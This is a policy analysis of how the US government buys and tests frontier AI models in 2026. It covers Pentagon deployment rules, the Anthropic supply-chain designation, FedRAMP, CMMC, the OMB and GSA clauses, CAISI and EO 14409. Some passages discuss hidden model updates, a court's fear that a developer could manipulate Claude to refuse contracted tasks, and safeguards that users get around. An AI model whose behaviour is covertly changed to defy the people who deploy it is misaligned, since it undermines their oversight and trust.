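Nobody outside the buying organisation normally has to confirm that a prototype succeeded. The Department of Defense (2022) clarified that the contracting officer for the production contract does not make that judgement and should get it from the agreements officer who handled the prototype. The procurement rule *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* requires the contracting officer to obtain "sufficient documentation" from the agreements officer. A major weapon, by contrast, cannot go beyond its first production batches until DOT&E has reported on it.

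Larger deals get more scrutiny. If a follow-on contract will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must determine in writing that the legal conditions are met and that the arrangement is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must also notify the defence committees of Congress. Prototype agreements with payments above $5 million must usually let GAO examine the company's records, with exceptions for companies that have not recently given the government audit access. GAO might find test results in those records, but probably only after the Pentagon has made its decision.

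Failing the success test also has a limited effect. The company loses the chance to receive a contract without competing for it, but the Pentagon can still buy the same model through a new competition or another existing contract. By contrast, a system needs Milestone C approval to enter production.

No success determination or follow-on production award appears to be public for any of the four agreements. The Pentagon may not have needed one to give its staff access to frontier models. When CDAO announced the awards, it said staff already had access to many of the latest models through an Army workspace and data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Access by those routes doesn't depend on whether a prototype succeeds.

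### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, while the prototype agreements were still running. The platform offers commercial models on a secure but unclassified network. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that it was for all 3 million department personnel. Five months later, more than 1.3 million people had used it and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*. The department said the platform had cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no figures on errors.

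That May 2026 announcement was mainly about agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks. The approvals cover networks that handle secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most sensitive systems, which officials informally call Impact Level 7 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The companies agreed to "lawful operational use".

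The terms of the new agreements are much less clear than those of the 2025 awards. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials did not give contract values, deployment dates, or the models that would run first. The department also did not name the type of agreement or describe any tests. The agreements with OpenAI and Google could be follow-ons to their prototypes, since both companies signed in both years. Those with Nvidia and Oracle could not be follow-ons, because neither company had a part in the four earlier awards.

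The Pentagon presumably checked the security of these systems before connecting them to secret networks. But a security check mainly tests whether data could leak or an intruder could get in, so a model can pass one and still give a commander bad advice.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

Much of this expansion follows an AI strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. In effect, speed is an entry criterion for frontier models at the Pentagon. A company that can deliver in a week will have an advantage over one that wants three months of joint testing first.

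Thirty days is not much time for operational testing, and the Pentagon also has to connect the model to its networks and authorise its use. Testers could start earlier if developers gave them access before release, as developers have done for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The strategy does not require developers to give the Pentagon's testers this early access.

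Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". The board can't waive the operational test law, but that law doesn't cover a subscription to a model. The board could probably waive many of the testing rules that do apply to a commercial model. The directive on autonomous weapons is also policy, not statute, and the strategy doesn't make clear whether the board can waive it.

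Two other orders affect what a contract can contain, but neither concerns how often a model makes dangerous mistakes. The first gave the Pentagon's chief buyer 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The second gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for models' "objectivity", which became another primary criterion for purchases.

Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The measure of mission effects could capture serious failures if officials define it well. Usage is a poor guide to safety because staff may rely heavily on a tool whose mistakes they don't notice.

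The strategy does help the buyer in one way, by requiring programme managers to insist on open designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. An office that can switch models quickly can more easily reject one that fails a test.

### NSPM-11 and control over updates

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, gives safety testing more attention. "Assurance" is one of four aims in the published text. National security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system keeps performing in conditions nobody planned for. People can shape a steerable system's behaviour towards given objectives, and can monitor and correct a controllable one.

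The definitions set no pass marks, and they mostly concern whether a model does what the military wants rather than whether it could help someone cause serious harm.

The memorandum's most useful provision for a staged purchase requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this rule for hosted models, an official will have to decide whether to approve every significant update, and could ask for new test results first. But the memorandum doesn't require the official to ask for them, and an official with 30 days to deploy each new model has a good reason to approve quickly.

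The rule could also delay safety fixes. If a developer finds that its model leaks secrets in response to a certain phrase, the agency will want the repair the same day. A sensible contract would let the developer make an emergency fix immediately and have the agency test it afterwards.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Since assurance is one of the policies, an agency could in principle use this power against a company that kept supplying unreliable models. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that people largely see the provision as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use.

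The published text of NSPM-11 sets no one-month deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry (2026) attribute one to it in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (War on the Rocks). The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay", and it gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their buying procedures for "rapid onboarding" from several suppliers.

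Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum did not make any office responsible for assurance or direct funding to it. This is mostly fair, although the memorandum does require the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods within the same 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But the memorandum doesn't assign anyone to run the tests on every new model, which is a much bigger job than writing the methods.

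### Anthropic's two conditions

In weapon purchases, the buyer usually sets the conditions and the supplier tries to meet them. In early 2026, however, Anthropic insisted on conditions for the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides how Claude may be used.

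The Pentagon had accepted a seller's conditions in the 2025 pilot, which was subject to OpenAI's usage policies. But the January strategy required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Both sides have good arguments. An elected government should not need a company's permission for lawful military operations, and a commander can't have a supplier objecting halfway through one. But suppliers of dangerous equipment routinely state its limits. If an engine maker warns that its engine will fail above a certain temperature, nobody calls that interference in military policy. A developer's limit on autonomous weapons is partly this sort of warning if the developer believes its model isn't reliable enough to fire without a human. A limit on surveillance is more clearly a judgement about policy.

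In late February, Hegseth announced that he had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade companies that do business with the military from using Anthropic's technology, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. The formal letters followed in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

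OpenAI, meanwhile, amended its new agreement with the Pentagon to bar domestic surveillance of US citizens and some uses of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The amendment left a lot of ambiguity, but it suggests the Pentagon would still accept some written limits on the same two subjects.

Under different laws, the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each of which has to be challenged in a different court, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March and has had opposite results.

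| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of title 10, on defence supply chains | Section 4713 of title 41, on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to pause the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | The Pentagon acted unlawfully, August | The designation stands, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
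| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had acted without giving it a fair process. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order (2026)* casts doubt on whether officials really feared sabotage. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and wrote "we are very close here". The government was also discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

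The judges in Washington gave more weight to the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that a dissatisfied buyer could simply not buy the model (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). But the majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

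For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and banning its use in defence work. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

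The majority's concern about hidden changes is serious for any buyer of a hosted model. Keeping an approved version on government computers and retesting each update would reduce the risk while still letting the government use the product. The designation does more to remove the risk of hidden changes by Anthropic, but it does not address the same risk from the eight companies on the classified networks.

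The designation may also make developers less candid about where their models are unreliable, which buyers need to know. A developer may not disclose its doubts if it thinks that ruling out a use could get it banned from all defence work.

### Whether testing has kept up

The Pentagon was relying on Claude in combat at around the time it broke with Anthropic. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate shows how much people had to check, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people could have shared the work. Over 38 days, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes.

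WinBuzzer reports that Palantir has since withdrawn Claude from its Pentagon platforms. If another model now does the same work, the Pentagon's experience with Claude will be only a rough guide to how well the new model performs.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon now deploys models faster than it can evaluate them. They say it removed barriers without building what should replace them, though they don't want the old rules back and think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. For example, the Pentagon went from one company on its most classified networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. It also missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on the projects' progress.

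They also think that rushed evaluation will eventually slow adoption. Operators who don't know when a model fails may trust it too much at first, then stop using it after a few unexpected failures.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but current models may do better. The Pentagon may also have classified tests that outsiders can't see. Still, their main claim fits with the staff shortages at DOT&E and at the office that teaches the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines.

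The Pentagon responds that delay is dangerous too. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that troops should not have to work with models that are months or years old.

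This argument is stronger for AI than it was for the F-35. Newer models are often more reliable, so a year of testing could keep staff on a worse model. Software is also much easier to fix than an aircraft, and an office can go back to the previous version in an afternoon. Releasing a model quickly and watching for problems is probably right for drafting letters or searching regulations.

The argument is much less convincing for targeting, because going back to the previous version doesn't undo a strike. The 30-day target doesn't distinguish between office work and targeting. The Pentagon could keep it for unclassified office work on GenAI.mil and drop it for any model that proposes targets. Targeting would then stay on the last approved version until testers had finished with the new one. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that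 would give those testers more information by requiring large AI contractors to report worrying behaviour in their models.

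## Purchase conditions already in use: cloud security, contractor cybersecurity and AI clauses

US agencies have long made companies meet a standard before they can sell to the government. A cloud company needs a security authorisation, and a defence contractor that handles sensitive information must assess its own cybersecurity. Since December 2025, agencies have also had to put terms on truthfulness and political neutrality into new contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These schemes mostly protect data and neutrality, and only a few of the terms require anyone to test how a model behaves, but a government that wanted safety gates for frontier models could build on any of them.

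### FedRAMP: one security review for many agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 because agencies were each checking the same cloud services from scratch. A company adopts security controls from a list published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with more controls for more sensitive data. It then pays an accredited outside assessor to test them. An agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but an official in each one must still authorise the service.

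For its first decade, FedRAMP was based on an OMB memorandum, and agencies often repeated each other's checks. Congress put the programme into law in December 2022. An agency must now presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate unless it can demonstrate a need for more. Those provisions expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

A similar presumption would help agencies that buy AI. An agency with two technical staff can't test a frontier model properly, but it could rely on tests that a better-equipped agency had accepted. This would work best for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so whichever agency buys it. Reliability depends much more on the task. A model that drafts letters well may misread medical claims, so each agency would still need to test the model on its own tasks.

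The traditional FedRAMP route has often taken a year or more, which is a long time for a frontier model. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, began piloting a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can check. That August, FedRAMP began prioritising conversational AI services for everyday use by federal staff. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and had to keep agency data separate from other customers' data.

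FedRAMP authorises the service around the model, including its servers, logins and data stores, so a developer may be able to replace the model without repeating the whole review. That makes it easier to deliver new models quickly, but an agency can learn very little from last year's authorisation about how this month's model behaves.

If a company stops meeting the requirements, FedRAMP can revoke its authorisation and agencies can stop using the service. FedRAMP does not cover national security systems, which include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The Pentagon adds its own requirements for sensitive data through the Impact Levels mentioned in its classified AI agreements.

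### CMMC: the outside assessors who never took over

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to the computers of companies that supply the Department of War, from missile makers to small machine shops. Companies that handle the department's unclassified but non-public information must have a specified CMMC level to win a contract.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
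| Information | Contract information not meant for the public | Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection |
| Security requirements | 15 | 110 | Level 2 plus further requirements |
| Assessment now | By the company, every year | By the company, every three years | Suspended |
| Assessment planned before July 2026 | By the company | By an outside assessor for many contracts, from November 2026 | By the government, from November 2027 |

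A company at Level 2 can pass conditionally with some requirements unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days. It must also affirm its compliance every year, or its status lapses. A company at Level 1 must meet every requirement before it can pass.

The Pentagon took years to introduce CMMC. It established the programme in 2020 and overhauled it in November 2021, dropping some levels and assessment requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* dates the final programme rule to October 2024. The first phase, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors on 10 November 2026.

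On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable. They had to remove them from existing contracts before the next option or during the next scheduled administrative change. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few assessments by its own staff.

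The main reason it gave was the burden on small companies. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion.

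Assessors were also in short supply. By late 2025 the scheme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, while the Pentagon expected tens of thousands of companies to eventually need an outside assessment. GAO had warned that the Pentagon had not shown that this workforce could meet demand.

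Suppliers mostly welcomed the suspension. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for information, and Davies said over half favoured the pause and some reform. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers follow federal policy. Davies accepted that the Pentagon still had to resolve this, but she said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and criticised CMMC for checking a company at a single point in time.

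The responses give less support to the argument about cost. *CMMC Pause*, in which the security company Hive Systems summarises reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. Many of these costs come from the security standard itself, which contractors have had to meet for years and which the Pentagon did not suspend. A company that finds outside certification ruinously expensive may not have done the work it had already promised.

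The task force was due to report on its 60-day review by mid-September, and Davies had committed to publishing the report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined several options. The simpler ones were more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer marking of sensitive information. Others would recognise work that companies had done under similar schemes, allow different deadlines for fixing gaps, or move to a newer version of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. At the end of October the Pentagon had not settled on any of these options or set a new date for outside assessments.

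A self-assessment does carry some legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Ramish and Prince warn that the pause may increase contractors' exposure. But the law applies only after a false claim has been made, and usually only if an employee or investigator discovers that the company's score was false.

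CMMC's history is discouraging for anyone who wants outside assessors to check AI models, because the Pentagon spent six years preparing to use such assessors and then stopped four months before they were due to take over. The burden would be very different for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and most could easily afford an assessment. A safety scheme could run into the same trouble if it applied to every small company that builds a product on someone else's model. It should require the main tests from the model's developer and ask the smaller company only about what it has changed.

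### The budget office's three memos

In April 2025, OMB issued memos M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. M-25-22 is mostly about getting good value and avoiding dependence on one supplier. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* highlights the memo's advice to buy American AI, keep rights over government data and define what a system has to achieve. Contractors should expect to negotiate terms such as error rates and availability, and agencies are encouraged to monitor performance after they sign.

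The memo on use has the stronger safety provisions. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its likely effects and test it under conditions that reflect the real task. An agency that can't see inside the model can test it by sending questions and studying the answers. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and keep suitable human oversight. An agency that doesn't follow the practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small pilots don't have to follow all of the practices.

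This is a gate on use that targets unreliable behaviour, but whether it applies depends on what the agency does with the AI. If an office uses a frontier model only to summarise emails, the use is probably not high-impact, even if the same model could help a criminal break into a power station.

The third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. A neutral one does not favour partisan views unless the user asks for them. Agencies must include both principles in new contracts for large language models and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way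 to report violations.

A company that won't comply can lose its eligibility for a contract. One that breaks the terms later could lose the contract and, as McCarter & English note, face a claim under the False Claims Act. These penalties are heavier than those most agencies attach to a model that is merely unreliable. The truth-seeking requirement overlaps with reliability, because a model that makes up legal cases would presumably violate it. But a truthful, neutral model could still give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

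### GSA's draft clause and the suppliers' objections

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a clause in its standard terms can reach a large part of the federal market. It proposed an AI clause on 6 March 2026 and gave companies two weeks to comment. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) describes a clause that would override a seller's own commercial terms. Contractors could use only American AI systems, could not train models on government data, and would be responsible for the AI companies whose products they used.

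Several provisions would have helped a cautious buyer. Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor had to give the government access to the old and new models side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. It also had to disclose, within seven days, any change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use or made outputs less truthful. The most useful provision let the government test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for "safety", and suspend use if it found a problem.

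But the draft did not define safety or require the government to run any tests. It also barred suppliers from refusing to produce outputs because of their own discretionary policies, which could arguably include a developer's rule against giving detailed help with pathogens. So GSA wanted to be told if a developer weakened its guardrails, but might have stopped the developer from applying those same guardrails.

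The draft dealt mainly with data and incidents. A contractor had to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours and then send daily updates. FedRAMP already requires cloud companies to report within one hour, and under the draft, FedRAMP's procedures would prevail where the two conflicted. Crowell & Moring considered it critical to determine when FedRAMP's procedures would prevail, because the two sets of rules differ so much.

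GSA published a revised version on 17 June and held a listening session in July. The revision narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data and exempted models that are part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase. It also clarified that companies keep ownership of training data and model weights they developed independently. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, welcomed these changes but still had serious objections.

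The association's main complaint was about secret tests. Under the June draft, the government does not have to disclose the data or methods it uses to evaluate a model, unless it relies on them to terminate the contract for a breach of the neutrality and truthfulness terms. The draft also sets no minimum time for the contractor to fix a fault before termination, and if the contract is terminated, the contractor pays for removing the system. The association fears that officials could use vague standards against a company they dislike, and it cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

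The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, as the association accepts, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. But the government could still publish the standard. The company building the invented radar knew that the radar had to run for 400 hours between failures, even though it didn't know what the weather would be on the day of the test. An AI supplier should know in advance what its model will be tested for and what score it needs, and it should have a fixed period to correct a failure.

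The association also objects to the definition of a "material change", which includes any modification that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Large software services may change hundreds of times a day, and almost any change could have some effect. This objection is convincing, because an agency that received hundreds of notices a day would soon stop reading them. A better rule would require notice when the developer replaces or retrains the model, changes its safety settings, or sees a clear drop in its test results.

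The exemption for common commercial products is another problem. The association points out that a very popular chatbot might qualify, so the clause could apply to a small company's specialised medical model but not to ChatGPT. GSA probably did not intend this, but a contracting officer in a hurry could read the clause that way.

GSA narrowed the clause in response to the March objections. It does not appear to have issued a final version or answered the August comments by early December.

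### The Energy Department's tests and penalties

On 8 May 2026, without waiting for GSA, the Energy Department issued an acquisition letter with its own contract clause, effective immediately. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function.

The letter covers much more than the neutrality named in its title. The office that wants the AI must assess its likely impact before asking for bids or, in simpler purchases, before the contract is awarded. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before the department signs the contract. Every covered system must undergo "validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness" before staff use it. Contracting staff should also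 include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in the solicitation.

These steps come fairly close to entry criteria for a contract and for deployment. But the letter does not name an independent tester or set a minimum score, so the office that wants the product could also choose the threshold and judge the result. The contractor must also check every year that its system still complies and give advance notice of changes reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety.

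The clause addresses dangerous capabilities only by requiring the contractor to describe, if the department asks, the "red-teaming and adversarial testing" it carried out before release. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful. The clause does not specify which dangers to test for or what happens if the results are bad. It also does not require any red-teaming, so a contractor could truthfully reply that it had done very little.

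None of the AI terms described here requires a model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before the government can buy it, although some observers predict that the government's voluntary testing will become a condition of sale.

The penalties in the Energy clause are better developed. The department has to accept and pay for the work only if the contractor complies. If the contractor breaks the terms, the department can give written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. If that fails, it can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure for future buyers or end the contract. Switching off one function is especially useful for AI, because an agency could stop a model from running code while staff continue to use it for translation. The Pentagon had a similar option when it accepted unfinished F-35s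 for training only, but it had to pay most of the price of each aircraft.

### The exemption for national security systems

One of the letter's two large exemptions covers the contracts under which outside organisations run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The department says that research makes it complicated to decide which models the rules should cover, and it has promised further guidance. The exemption is understandable, since a laboratory may need to study a model because it is unreliable. But the laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons, so the exemption excludes some of the department's most sensitive work from the rules.

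The other exemption is for national security systems, although the letter encourages staff to apply its terms to them where practicable. The OMB memos on use and purchase also exclude these systems. The rules could therefore require an agency to test an AI system that helps decide benefit claims but not require the Pentagon to test one that ranks targets.

National security agencies have their own policies, and the letter cites several, including the directive on autonomous weapons. That directive usually requires no senior review for software that only suggests targets, so a buyer who consults it may find no specific test to apply. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for testing throughout a system's life. But McCarter & English note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy redefined responsible AI to mean models without ideological "tuning" or supplier limits on lawful military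 use.

The Pentagon's latest guidance on AI contracts has the same emphasis. In a memo of 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, the head of its contracting policy office, told buyers that compliance with the White House's neutrality and truthfulness directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo comes with three templates. One helps the office that wants the AI choose which documents to request, another tells bidders what to submit, and the third provides contract wording.

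The guidance notes that suppliers further from the original developer will usually have less information. But if the Pentagon accepts weaker evidence from them, companies will have little reason to negotiate for better access to the developer's test results.

Pentagon offices can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. An office buying a model for targeting could ask for the developer's red-team results along with the documents on neutrality. It could also add a term requiring government testers to approve each new version before the office pays for it.

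## Government testing before release: CAISI and the June 2026 executive order

An office that wants government testers to approve each new version of a model will usually have to look outside its own agency, because most agencies have neither the specialists nor a secure place to run dangerous tests. Many buyers also can't see classified information about threats. A central tester could examine each model once and share the result with every agency.

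Two US government bodies could inform safety reviews of frontier AI purchases. CAISI, a small office within NIST, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2026, President Trump made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. Both can learn things about a model that an ordinary buyer can't, but little of this information seems to reach buyers in a form they could use to decide whether a purchase should go ahead.

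### CAISI's agreements and resources

CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Jessica Tillipman's essay on government contracts, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), notes that CAISI had by then reported more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

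The agreements give CAISI better access than most customers could negotiate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, it can evaluate models before and after public release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these versions is useful because a model that normally refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and users sometimes get around the refusal. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's page under its new name, describes its evaluations as unclassified and focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

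CAISI is also linked to purchasing through a memorandum of understanding it signed with GSA in March 2026. It agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI models. USAi could become a central gate if GSA offered only models that had done well enough in CAISI's tests. But agreeing to support evaluations doesn't give CAISI the power to block a model, and it isn't clear whether an agency choosing a model on USAi can see CAISI's findings.

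CAISI is very small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Pentagon expected to save thirty times CAISI's budget each year by cutting its independent test office. No current staff count appears to be public, but people have left, including two directors in 2026. The administration fired one within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

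Two former officials said the White House recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please AI companies, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring CAISI more money. More money would help, but CAISI seems to lack the legal protection that the Pentagon's test office has against officials quietly rewriting its reports to Congress.

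### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
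2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

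Tillipman reports that the draft allowed 90 days of access. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after technology leaders objected by telephone, and the president signed the shorter version 12 days later. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. They end when the partners get the model, so the government may have longer to prepare for public release if the partners' trial lasts a while.

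Under the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The order doesn't mention buying a model, so an agency that refused to buy untested ones would not contradict it.

The disclaimer also does not limit the government's other powers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that about two weeks after the signing, the government allowed only citizens to access two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the administration required a suspension because of advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that saw this might well volunteer for testing even if it did not want government contracts.

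| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber only |
| Standard | No published pass mark | Classified threshold |
| Who decides | CAISI reports its findings | The director of the NSA designates the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The order lets officials share the benchmark assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it doesn't require them to share the assessments with agencies deciding whether to buy the model. Testing under the classified scheme might therefore reveal a serious problem that a civilian purchasing office never hears about.

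A voluntary scheme can also miss models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the reviews are too short. The order provided no new money, and the service says it is unclear what resources will support the benchmarking.

### What came out after the deadline

The benchmark and the framework for developers were due by 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official saying the framework was "complete by the deadline". Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies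 that might take part would see it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. That claim goes further than the order, which gives officials no power to block a release. The group has a stronger point that outsiders can't check how the scheme works in practice.

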